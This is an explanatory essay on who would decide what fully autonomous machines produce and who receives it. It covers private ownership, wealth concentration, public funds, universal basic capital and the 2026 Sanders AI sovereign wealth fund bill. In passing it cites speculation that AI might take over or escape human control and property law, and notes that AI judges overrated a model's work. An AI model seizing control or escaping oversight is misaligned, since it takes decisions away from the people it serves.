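# Who would decide what fully autonomous machines produce, and for whom

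## What has to be decided when machines do all the work

In autonomous production, machines do both the physical work and the managing, with no human needed at any step. No economy runs this way today, but economists, lawyers and computer scientists have begun to study the possibility, partly because it would remove the people who, in every earlier economy, ran production and could claim a share of the output for doing so.

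Even if machines did all the work, land, energy and materials would still be limited, and steel used for a hospital can't also be used for a ship. Someone or something would have to decide what to make, who receives it and how much of the output to use for building more machines. These three decisions make up allocation. People who write about autonomous production disagree about who should make them and who actually would.

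### Autonomous production and ordinary automation

The computer scientist David McAllester considers a strict version of the idea in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026): an economy with no human involvement in production, "either in manufacturing or in management". Automating management is the newer part. Ordinary automation has been taking over physical work since the age of water and steam, and for most of that time it made human managers more useful. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), earlier machines substituted for physical effort and complemented human thinking, while AI increasingly substitutes for the thinking too. A car plant full of welding robots is automated in the ordinary sense, but people still choose the model, order the steel and work out what to do when a supplier goes bankrupt.

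In the law article *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) compares a vending machine with an automated newsletter. Both sell without a shop assistant, but somebody has to refill the vending machine, whereas the newsletter's software also handles production: it gathers articles from the web, sorts them by topic and mails them to subscribers. The software can manage the newsletter too, by tracking which stories readers stay with longest, adjusting the selection accordingly and tying the price to demand. With automated payments added, Fagan sees no insurmountable barrier to a newsletter that runs indefinitely with nobody overseeing it.

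The example slightly overstates how autonomous the machines are. People wrote the articles that the newsletter gathers, and other people keep the servers and power stations running. The newsletter is autonomous only if their work is not counted. For a whole economy to be autonomous, the entire chain behind each product would have to run without people, including the mines, the repairs and the factories that build the machines.

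Fagan says firms keep human managers because owners can't write down in advance everything a manager will need to know. An owner who orders a manager to buy raw materials at a fixed price loses money when the market price falls. "Buy at the lowest price" is a better instruction, but it still goes wrong if the cheapest supplier sells poor material or is in trouble with regulators. So owners give managers discretion, and a machine can replace a manager only when it can handle surprises for which nobody wrote a rule. Fagan thinks machines will be able to do this in at least some domains, and that oversight will then fade, much as nobody now checks a pocket calculator by hand. The legal analysis assumes this forecast about technology but can't show that it is correct.

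People could also still work in an economy where no human is needed. The economist Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. In Restrepo's (2025) model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep doing some of the supplementary work. They might still act in plays or cut each other's hair, and production would count as autonomous here as long as nothing essential depended on their work.

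*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) splits the tasks in an economy into an automated part, with weight β, and a part where human input remains essential, with weight 1 − β. Ordinary automation raises β, and autonomous production is the limiting case in which β equals 1. Whether β reaches 1 matters a good deal for who decides what is produced, because at any lower value production still needs some people's work, and they could refuse to do it.

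### The three decisions

Textbooks commonly say that an economy has to decide what to produce, how to produce it and for whom. With autonomous production, how to produce becomes largely an engineering problem for the machines. But when a method affects people directly, for example by polluting a river, choosing that method is in effect a choice about what to produce, because dirty water is one of the products. Reinvestment should be treated as a separate decision.

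The first decision is what to make. In McAllester's model, people decide this through their purchases, which work like votes, and an economy that responds to them is in one sense aligned with what people want. McAllester concedes that rich people have more votes than poor people, whose needs are more pressing. McAllester says prices would reflect human values better if every consumer had the same universal basic income (UBI), a cash payment to everyone. A planning office or a referendum could also decide which goods to make.

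Deciding who receives the output is separate from deciding what to produce. At present, people's pay for work determines much of what they receive. In Restrepo's model, labour income's share of GDP falls towards zero as computing power expands, so people's claims to output would have to rest on ownership, citizenship, need or someone's generosity instead of wages.

Someone must also decide how much output to reinvest. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* uses the term "artificial labour" for AI that does workers' tasks. It functions as labour in production, but people can reproduce, accumulate and own it like capital. An ordinary firm that buys more machines must still find staff to run them, and the supply of staff depends on births, schooling and migration. Artificial labour does not have this limit. Whoever decides how much output to turn into machines therefore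 also decides how big the workforce will be in ten years, and how much people go without in the meantime.

Different people or institutions could make each of the three decisions. Consumers could decide what to make through their purchases, a parliament could decide who receives what by setting a cash payment, and the boards of the companies that own the machines could decide how much to reinvest by holding back part of the profit. Most rich countries already have some mixture of these arrangements. McAllester's model shows that the first decision can be analyzed largely apart from the other two. The model offers a lot on what to make. But it sets aside whether purchasing power is fairly distributed, and its optimality condition describes an economy at a single moment, without growth, so it offers almost nothing on who receives what or how much to reinvest.

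These decisions affect one another, though. Output used to build new machines cannot be consumed. And if purchases guide production, whoever decides who receives income also indirectly decides whose tastes shape what the factories make.

### Title, effective control and benefit

Naming the owner may not settle who decides what the machines produce, because ownership usually combines three things that different people can hold. Title is legal ownership of the machines or of what they make. Effective control is the power to change what the machines do, whoever holds title. Benefit is the receipt of the output, or of the income from selling it.

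Pension funds divide ownership, control and benefit among different people. For example, a retired teacher's fund may have shares in a refrigerator company. Typically, the fund's trustees hold title to the shares, and an investment firm they hire picks the shares and often votes them. The company's executives decide what the factory makes. The teacher receives a monthly pension and probably doesn't know which companies the fund invests in.

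The teacher's position is tolerable largely because the people in the middle owe legal duties. For corporate managers these are duties of loyalty and care, which Fagan expects to matter less as machines take over business judgment. A manager would then resemble a trustee, who looks after property, more than a director, who makes commercial choices. For now, Delaware and other US jurisdictions require every director of a corporation to be a natural person. It is doubtful that this guarantees human control, because by Fagan's reasoning a director might satisfy the duty to monitor a superior algorithm by doing little more than checking that the software is up to date.

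The same separation appears in proposals for sharing the gains from AI. In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, the economist Branko Milanovic (2026) compares two of them. One would give each citizen shares in the top AI companies, with no right to resell them. The other would nationalise the companies and put the profits in a sovereign wealth fund (a fund of assets that a state owns), which would pay out to all citizens. Milanovic judges that the two would distribute the money similarly. They differ in control, because the state would control the companies under nationalisation, but no outside body would under the share scheme.

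### How autonomous production is in late 2026

Some production today is heavily automated, but almost none is autonomous. The world's factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). Yet the average is only 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, and even South Korea, which has the highest density, has 1,066, or about one robot for every nine workers. Some plants do run "lights-out", with nobody on the floor. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) finds the convincing cases in high-volume, low-variety work, such as a machining cell that makes the same part for weeks and can run unattended through a night shift. A change in the product mix, or one fixture drifting out of position, can disrupt such a plant, and much equipment-monitoring software can only report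 a fault to a person, who then has to act. Quality Magazine reports that most manufacturers aren't pursuing full lights-out operation across their networks. BMW is testing a humanoid robot in South Carolina that moves components from containers into trolleys, but a company executive admits that such robots are still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics expects no mass adoption of humanoids as universal factory helpers in the near or medium term.

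AI is advancing faster in office work. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gives AI systems 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best system managed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026, according to a Chinese-language article, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and stronger models have come out since. In the same round of tests, AI systems used in place of the human judges overrated one model's work nearly threefold. This bears more directly on management, because telling good work from bad is a large part of a manager's job. A few experiments have let AI systems run small businesses, but the near future in ordinary firms looks more like the one Sandle describes in *Fully autonomous AI hits reality*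 (2026), with selective automation, tighter controls, and people supervising increasingly capable AI agents.

### Ten people and 1,000 machines

The competing answers are easier to compare in a small imaginary economy. Ten people live on the output of 1,000 equally productive machines, which together make 100 units of goods a year with no human help. One person owns 700 of the machines, three people own 100 each, and six own none.

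| | Machines held by each | Units each, if output follows title | Units each, in an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large owner | 700 | 70 | 10 |
| Three small owners | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Six people without machines | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The three small owners get 10 units either way, so the choice of distribution matters only to the other seven people. Both columns assume that the ten people consume everything; if 20 units go into building machines, 80 remain to share. If purchases guide production, the large owner has 70% of the influence over what is made when output is divided by ownership, and 10% when it is divided equally.

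The people who own the machines may not control them, even in an economy this small. Suppose the four owners pool their machines in a company with one vote per machine. The large owner wins every vote by 700 to 300, so the small owners keep their title and their 10 units but have no say. If all ten people have one vote each instead, the six who own no machines can outvote the four owners. And if one of those six has the only password to the control software, that person effectively controls all 1,000 machines without owning any.

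The question of who should decide, or would, has five main answers. If private owners decide, whoever owns a machine controls what it produces, so the large owner decides how 70 units are used. If the public decides, the ten decide together how all 100 units are used, by voting or through bodies that answer to them. A uniform rule is a formula fixed in advance, such as an equal split every year, that treats every claimant alike and leaves no one discretion over shares. A machine steward is an AI system that allocates the units on people's behalf, by its own judgment of their good, and it might give 15 units to someone who is ill and 5 to someone who wants little. Finally, the machines might act for themselves or have no owner, and some or all of the 100 units would then belong to none of the ten.

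## The view that private owners should decide

Most rich countries already leave production largely to private owners, and the simplest plan for autonomous production is to keep doing so. People would own the machines as they now own shares and land, and would decide what the machines aim for. Their aim would usually be profit, which they could earn only if the machines made things that people would buy.

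Buyers would therefore decide much of what the machines produce. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that a firm's demand for machines ultimately depends on what consumers will pay. If buyers will pay little for the trillionth chip, another chip factory is worth little, however efficiently it makes chips. An owner with bad judgment also wastes only their own machines, and a customer turned away by one owner can try another.

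This protection against concentrated power may be the best reason for private ownership once machines can manage. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect private ownership to make inequality extreme unless governments step in. Yet in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they write that the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy at all is presumably to spread "real power" widely. Without that benefit, they say, the state might as well own all the capital and share the proceeds equally. So this argument for private ownership depends on many people owning machines. A single owner of all 1,000 machines in the ten-person economy would have as much power as any planning office and would not be accountable to voters.

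### The right to decide what a contract leaves open

Owners have the right to decide whatever contracts leave open about their property, which economists call the residual control right. A landlord who has let a flat can't move back in before the lease ends, but can still decide what the lease doesn't cover. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls arriving at the idea with Sanford Grossman in the summer of 1983, when the two economists were trying to explain why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Real contracts leave out important things, so someone must have the right to decide them. Hart and Grossman concluded that owning something means having this right.

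Hart's example is a power plant next to a coal mine. Their owners sign a long contract for coal, but it doesn't say how much ash the coal may contain. Ten years later, coal with a lot of ash turns out to be cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn. The mine's owner can supply it without breaking the contract, and can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive for the plant. If the plant's owner had bought the mine beforehand, they could have ordered the cleaner coal and dismissed a manager who refused. ProMarket notes that this is close to Marx's view of the firm, except that Marx sees exploitation where Hart sees an efficient allocation.

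Instructions also don't settle every question, as Fagan's example of buying raw materials showed. Under private ownership, the owner would settle the rest. For instance, if a machine were told to make whatever sells best, the owner would decide whether it may sell weapons or stop making an unprofitable medicine that 40 people need.

Ownership would also give more control than it does now. Hart notes that buying the mine would achieve little if its manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge raise for changing the coal. Machines that could manage the mine would replace her, and if they obeyed the owner, the owner would no longer have to bargain with anyone inside the business.

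The same theory also contains an argument for dispersed ownership, but AI weakens it. A manager who owns the mine profits from every improvement she thinks of. If she becomes an employee, her boss can veto her ideas or take part of the gain, so she has less reason to look for them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, build a model of this with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run branches of a café chain. In the model, λ measures how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both branches together, and α is the fraction of the effort's value that the manager could realise without headquarters. Ownership by headquarters is certain to produce more in total if

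λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could realise 20% of the value on their own, for example, coordination would have to raise the value of their effort by more than 60%.

Local owners do better in the model when they have knowledge that they can't hand over, such as a sense of what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning in 1945. But AI systems can record and copy more and more of this knowledge, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries as a result. A fully autonomous café would also have no local manager to motivate. Dispersed ownership may still be worth having as a check on power, but it becomes harder to defend as the most efficient arrangement.

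### Freeman's case for worker shareholding

Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, accepts private ownership and asks who the owners should be. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, published by IZA World of Labor, he imagines a robot that can do a person's job for the same pay. If the worker owns the robot, they keep the income and have every day free. If someone else owns it, the worker has to look for a new job at lower pay, and the owner collects the worker's old wage.

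Freeman (2018), in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, summarizes the argument in three "laws of robo-economics". The first is that robots become better substitutes for human workers over time. The second is that robots become less expensive, which pushes wages down wherever people compete with them. The third is that the effect on incomes depends on who owns the technology. Freeman accepts that new kinds of jobs may appear, but expects firms to develop machines for those too if the pay is high enough to make it worthwhile.

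Freeman wants workers to own part of what replaces them, through shares, stock options or profit-sharing. In 2015, 15.5 million Americans already worked for firms with employee stock ownership plans or similar schemes, and employees owned about a fifth of those firms by value. But individual holdings were modest, with a median of $10,000 in 2014 among private-sector workers who held shares in their employer. Freeman estimates that spreading such schemes more widely might add around 5% to median income, and concedes that this couldn't offset a large shift of income to machines. So Freeman also wants people to own capital across the whole economy, through pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds.

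A more basic problem with worker shareholding is that autonomous production leaves no workers to hold the shares. It also removes the scheme's main economic advantage, which is that people work harder for a company they partly own. The scheme makes more sense as a way to spread ownership before autonomous production arrives, and Freeman urges governments to experiment now, while firms still need workers to introduce the machines. But people who never had a job that came with shares, or who are born later, would get nothing from it except by gift or inheritance.

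Freeman also uses "ownership" to mean both voting shares and claims on profit, but only voting shares give any residual control. A worker with only a profit share would benefit from the machines but have no more say over them than the retired teacher has over the refrigerator company.

### How ownership could concentrate

Even if many people owned machines at the start, that might not last. Suppose each owner in the ten-person economy receives what their machines produce, so the large owner gets 70 of the 100 units. One unit of output can become one new machine, and machines never wear out. The large owner consumes 10 units, the same as each small owner, and turns the other 60 into machines. Everyone else consumes all they receive. A year later, the large owner's share of the machines has risen from 70% to 71.7%, or 760 of 1,060.

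The new machines help to build more machines, so if nobody's habits change, the large owner's share passes 90% after 16 years. The small owners still get 10 units each, but they lose influence over what the economy produces. In the first year, the large owner already decides that 60 of the 100 units will be machines and only 40 will be things to consume. Consumption figures don't show this loss of influence, because all four owners consume the same amount.

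The small owners could hold their position by saving at the same rate, but they would have to live on about 1.4 units a year.

Trammell and Patel published their essay about this process on 29 December 2025. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital used to need workers, and a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose, so the process corrected itself. Once machines need no human hands, an extra machine is useful however many there already are, and this correction stops.

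Trammell and Patel say income inequality would stabilise after full automation if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. They suggest it would stabilise at a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 means that one person has it all. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Their estimate is so high because income would depend on ownership, which is already very unequal. The wealthiest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the bottom half hold 1%.

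They also doubt that people would save equally or earn equal returns. Some people will save more than others, and their fortunes will grow faster. Rich investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. New founders still become rich today, but that would end if the entrepreneurs were machines that somebody already owned.

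Heavy savers would have a growing influence on what the economy makes. In a June 2026 discussion with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its wealth as dividends and spend the money, but would rather have the company build data centres. Trammell agreed that people who never tire of accumulating capital would save the most and eventually hold most of the wealth. If wealth determined what was produced, most of the economy's resources could then go to expanding it, even if the great majority of people would have preferred something else.

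### Doubts about the forecast

Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income, but calls a share of 100% a knife-edge case. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, labour's share vanishes only if capital keeps growing forever. Capital can do so only if the return on one more machine always exceeds the return savers demand plus the share of its value a machine loses each year. Rapid progress raises the required return, because next year's machines make this year's obsolete. If savers want 3% and hardware loses 30% of its value a year, each new machine has to return more than 33%, no matter how many already exist.

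This is a good objection to the claim that labour income will disappear, but a much weaker one to the claim that ownership will concentrate. Suppose a tenth of the machines in the ten-person economy wear out every year. The large owner loses 70 and builds 60, while the small owners lose 30 between them and build none. The total shrinks to 960 machines, but the large owner's share rises from 70% to 71.9%.

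A milder forecast is that everyone will have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate and the inequality that exists at the transition will last forever. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025, Scott Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt this, though he admits that they degenerate into science fiction. AI might kill everyone, or take over and level out fortunes by itself. Rich people might divide their wealth among thousands of children. The widest gap might be between generations, because people who had invested a basic income for 1,000 years would be vastly richer than newborns.

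Alexander considers one of the eight, government intervention, "pretty likely". Voters may tolerate billionaires while the economy needs capitalism to grow, but feel less generous towards immortal plutocrats who do nothing. If governments do intervene, private owners won't make the final decision. Alexander also sees company structure as a possible safeguard. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to a nonprofit, and Alexander would push AI companies back towards that model.

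Ben Thompson, who is more relaxed about ownership, asks in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* whether it matters who owns the robots if they can meet every material desire. But the robots' ability to meet a desire doesn't ensure that they will. In the ten-person economy, six people receive nothing, however productive the machines are, unless an owner or a government decides otherwise.

Thompson also doubts that such capable machines would stay under human control and today's property law. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, raises the same doubt in *Dos Capital*. Mowshowitz accepts as "basic math" that the forecast of ever-rising inequality follows from its premises, but argues that these include the unstated assumptions that people will remain the main holders of capital and that the law will respect their claims indefinitely. Those doubts apply to private ownership as a plan at least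 as much as to the forecast, because shares are worthless if nobody honours the owners' claims.

### Buyers without income

If purchases work like votes, as they do in McAllester's model, people with no money have no vote. This was a smaller problem when most adults could earn a wage. In the ten-person economy it affects six people, and using the machines to grow food for them would earn no money.

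The owners could do without six hungry people as customers, because the large owner's order for 60 new machines is enough demand to keep factories running at full capacity. The owners would see no fall in profits to suggest that anything was wrong. According to Imas, output would shrink only if owners reached a hard limit on what they wanted to spend and also declined to invest the rest. Patel finds it crazy to suppose that they would stop building data centres just as AI became so productive.

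The six might still sell things that people want from other people. Imas found in an experiment that buyers would pay much more for a one-off art print if a person had made it than if an AI had, although the difference shrank when there were 500 copies. If the large owner paid each of the six 2 units a year to sing, they would together have 12 units to spend and some influence over production. But this would last only as long as the owner liked singing. Patel adds that money would leave this human economy, because singers buy machine-made goods and machines don't hire singers.

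Defenders of private ownership can reply that a government could redistribute income and still let owners decide what to produce, and that this might cost little. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* calculates that after a hundredfold rise in wealth, redistributing 1% of it would keep people without savings as well off as they are today. The US government already redistributes about 25% of income. Mowshowitz thinks that people without capital would starve if everything were left to markets, but that a very small tax would prevent this.

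The ten-person economy is poorer and needs a bigger tax. Suppose a government takes 30% of everyone's output and pays it back equally, 3 units to each person. The large owner ends up with 52 units, each small owner still has 10, and each of the six others has 3. The owners run the machines as before, but the six now have 18% of the spending power, so some machines will start making what those six want.

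This gives the six some say over what is made, but it only slows the concentration of ownership. The large owner can still consume 10 units and reinvest 42, which raises that owner's share of the machines to 71.2%. Trammell and Patel similarly conclude that when large investors earn better returns than small ones, a flat tax on consumption with equal payments to everyone delays complete concentration but doesn't prevent it. They would therefore tax capital itself, at rates that rise with wealth. To keep the large owner's share at 70% in the original example, 18 of the 60 new machines would have to go to other people, or 3 to each of the six.

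Trammell suggests that a government could raise a broad tax, use it to buy shares and give them to everyone. This is a version of universal basic capital (UBC). Imas likes personal shares partly because people who live on a government payment depend on whoever is in power.

Owners can resist a tax on capital by saving less or by building elsewhere. Albrecht argues that savers will build fewer machines until their after-tax return is back to the level they require, and that wages will fall as a result. With autonomous production there may be few wages left to cut, but fewer machines would still mean less output to share. Moving capital abroad would also become quicker. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal capital in two countries who responds to a tax in one by putting all new investment in the other. The investor would need about a decade to have twice as much capital there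 as in the taxing country if returns were 5% a year, but only a year if they were 100%.

Even a tax that worked would shift some decisions from owners to the government. Once the government sets what everyone receives, owners no longer decide who gets the output. If it also taxes owners heavily enough to keep ownership dispersed, it partly decides what gets reinvested. Owners would still choose what their machines make, but they would be competing for money that came partly from the government.

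## The view that the public should decide

A government that taxes private owners heavily enough to keep ownership dispersed already makes some of their decisions for them. Supporters of collective control would go further and have the public own some or all of the machines, or the companies that run them, and vote on how to use them. By the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of every large AI company, President Trump was discussing smaller, voluntary stakes, and socialists disagreed about whether either plan would give the public control.

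### The case for a vote as well as a payment

One argument for public control starts with how companies made AI. According to the findings in U.S. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, AI is a public resource that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including generations of books, songs, computer code and research. Companies took this work without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth. *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism*, in Current Affairs, draws the broader conclusion that no individual can ethically own the chatbot because everyone produced it.

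The fact that people supplied the data for AI is a better argument for sharing the income than for sharing the decisions. A songwriter collects royalties from a radio station without getting a vote on its programmes. It's also unclear which public should benefit. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) recounts an objection from Cecilia Rikap, who notes that the data came from people all over the world. Rikap thinks American nationalisation would do people in other countries a further injustice, and wants international, democratic control instead. Autonomous production would also need land, copper and power stations, which don't come from people's data.

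The other argument is that people with no wage and no property would depend on whoever sent their monthly payment to keep sending it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, explain why this worries people. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because elites needed skilled workers, and skilled workers in cities could strike if denied the vote. Workers would lose that leverage once robots did all the work. Trammell and Ho say this worry may be too fatalistic, because every developed country already supports elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value. But they understand why people would want a firmer guarantee than the continued cooperation of the wealthy.

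Votes in the companies that own the machines would let people influence production directly, instead of only spending what they receive. The LPE Project, a network of scholars who study law and political economy, argues that a tax companies pay in shares raises money like any other tax, but also gives the public a voice alongside private investors.

### From charity to stop switches

Trammell and Ho rank five ways of sharing the gains from full automation by how much control each gives citizens over the machines. They leave aside how much money the government raises, so that no scheme ranks higher just because it is better funded.

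Philanthropy gives citizens the least control. The robots' owners would make a yearly gift to everyone else, and each would keep giving in order to keep the other owners' cooperation. Citizens could only accept the gift, and a quarrel among the owners could end it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

With UBI, citizens can spend their payment as they like and vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate any company that does business in the country. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder, though citizens still have to act through their government. The state keeps its votes and dividends even if a company moves abroad, where the state might not be able to tax it.

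Under universal basic capital (UBC), citizens own company shares directly, rather than through the government, and collect the dividends wherever the company moves. How much control this gives them depends on whether the shares carry votes.

The last arrangement is UBC with "kill switches". Each citizen would own particular machines, fitted with a device for quickly directing, shutting down or even destroying them. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish, and that putting such devices into critical infrastructure could be immensely risky. They include it to show how far control could go, and compare it to a strike, because people with no labour left to withhold could switch off some capital instead.

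The comparison with a strike works only if other people need the machines that stop. A strike hurts an employer because the employer's equipment is useless without workers. In the ten-person economy, each machine works independently of the others, so people who switched off their own machines would lose their income without hurting the large owner. If they owned the power station that ran all 1,000 machines, they could stop the whole economy. The design of such a scheme would therefore depend mainly on which machines people received.

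### The same incomes with different votes

In the ten-person economy, the 30% tax gives each of the six people without machines 3 units. The government could instead set up a fund that took 30% of each owner's machines, 300 in all, and paid out what those machines made in equal shares. Or it could divide the 300 machines equally among the ten people, which would be UBC. Everyone's income is the same in all three cases, but if each machine carries one vote, the distribution of votes differs.

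| | Large owner | Each of three small owners | Each of the other six | Public fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in all three cases (units) | 52 | 10 | 3 | – |
| Votes with the tax | 70% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Votes with the fund | 49% | 7% | 0% | 30% |
| Votes with UBC | 52% | 10% | 3% | – |

The large owner wins every vote under the tax, but under the fund holds only 49% and needs at least one ally. The fund and the three small owners can then narrowly outvote the large owner if they all agree. If the ten people decide by majority how the fund votes, the six without machines control 30% of the votes.

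UBC gives those six only 18% between them, in separate holdings, and returns 30 machines to the large owner, enough to restore that owner's majority. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than UBC would. Their ranking holds for each person's direct control of some capital, but not always for the amount people control together.

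People could also use a UBI to buy voting shares themselves, so it isn't obvious that the government should choose for them. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons why it should. People might save too little or invest badly, because they grew up in a world where they could live off their work. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, including people who would never have bought a share to get that protection. And one large fund may invest more cheaply and get into deals that are closed to small savers.

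In the example, the fund wouldn't keep the large owner below half for long. If the fund pays out everything it earns and the large owner again reinvests 42 units, the large owner will have a majority a year later, with 532 of 1,042 machines. To rule out a private majority permanently, the public would need to own half of the existing machines and half of every new one.

### The Sanders bill and its rivals

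The bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026 would give the public half the shares in any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, the computing equipment inside them or advanced robotics. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. It would do the same whenever it issued more, so the public's half would never shrink. The fund would get half of every class of shares, so founders who hold special shares with extra votes couldn't use them to outvote it.

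Seven commissioners would vote the shares and put as many directors as possible on each company's board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Their directors could pursue these goals even when it cost the company money, and other shareholders couldn't challenge them for doing so. The commission would publish its votes at least every quarter. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

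Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. The payout would total $350 billion, and the bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to raise it. If the money came from dividends, companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), forecasters expect US investment in AI to reach almost $600 billion in 2026. A decision about the payout would therefore also be a decision about reinvestment. Unless Congress accepted a smaller payout or found the money elsewhere, companies might have to build fewer machines or borrow more.

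The bill had no official cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026), and the Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality. But the Trump administration was having its own debate about funds and UBC. Fortune cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, personal investment accounts for children. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a public stake of 5%, the smallest figure that Tom's Hardware had seen. That stake could bring in a lot of money, but the other shareholders could easily outvote the public.

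### Socialist and worker-ownership proposals

Some socialists consider half too little. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that the case for going further is stronger than most people realise. Cooper (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ meeting with tech CEO sparks discussion on public ownership*, calls for 100% public ownership under workers' control. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects nationalisation altogether, arguing that bosses designed AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a new owner wouldn't change that. The point about labour would matter less in autonomous production, which has no labour left to cheapen, but the point about power would still apply.

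Others think the argument about percentages misses the harder problem. Meyerson (2026) quotes Michael Harrington, the founder of the Democratic Socialists of America, who used to say that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the question was whether he could socialize it. Similarly, Jacobin's case for democratising AI is that the people whose lives it reshapes should decide how companies develop and use it, rather than elected officials, engineers or shareholders.

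Chapman (2026), in *AI Socialism*, describes how the public might decide. Data-centre technicians, model developers, grid workers and people who work under automated management would elect councils with access to budgets, safety reports and plans for new systems. Delegates would have limited mandates, and voters could recall them. Patients, tenants, students and others affected by a system would also have seats, and local juries of citizens could review facilities. A national fund might own important computing assets, but not as a monopoly. Chapman draws on the Dutch council communist Anton Pannekoek, who warned that replacing private bosses with state-appointed managers wouldn't give workers control.

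Autonomous production would leave no technicians or grid workers to elect the councils. The seats for patients and tenants would survive, since people would still fall ill and need homes. Full automation would therefore turn workers' control into control by citizens, or by whichever citizens a decision affected most. *Who Should Own the Robots?*, in The New Republic, proposes making displaced workers owners of the capital that replaced them. That also depends on people having had jobs, so, like employee share schemes, it would leave out people born later.

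### Whether a public owner would have too much power

A government that owned every machine would control everyone's livelihood, and it would no longer need people's work or taxes. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) worries that even the half-share in Sanders's plan would give the government major control over AI companies and a reason to make sure they never fail. The bill forbids the fund to rescue failing companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money, and might want to if millions of voters relied on the payout.

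Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, support public stakes in companies but complain that the Trump administration acquired its stakes with little or no public discussion. The administration demanded 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for a grant that the previous administration had awarded, and later announced deals with more than two dozen other companies. The far-left World Socialist Web Site (2026) sees both Trump's stakes and Sanders's bill as a fusion of the state with the AI monopolies.

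The U.S. Senate bill would give the fund some independence from the president. The president would appoint the seven commissioners but could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and no more than four could belong to one party. But four is a majority, and the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up all the lists of candidates, so a party that held both chambers and the presidency could probably control the commission.

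People also disagree about what a government would do with its power. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that a government with AI shares would behave too much like an investor and be tempted to loosen regulations, suppress competition and push AI into places where it doesn't belong. They note that Norway's fund doesn't seem to have made its oil companies greener. Even a small stake would create this incentive, because 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). American Action Forum has the opposite fear, that public directors would neglect profit to advance political agendas and that suppliers would compete for friends in the White House. Both could be right, since the same fund might favour the share price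 in most years and political allies before an election.

American Action Forum also objects that one owner would have directors on every competing company's board. The bill bans the commission from coordinating competitors, but it's unclear how anyone could enforce the ban when all the directors must pursue the same goals. Customers would also gain less from switching companies if the same commission had a say in all of them.

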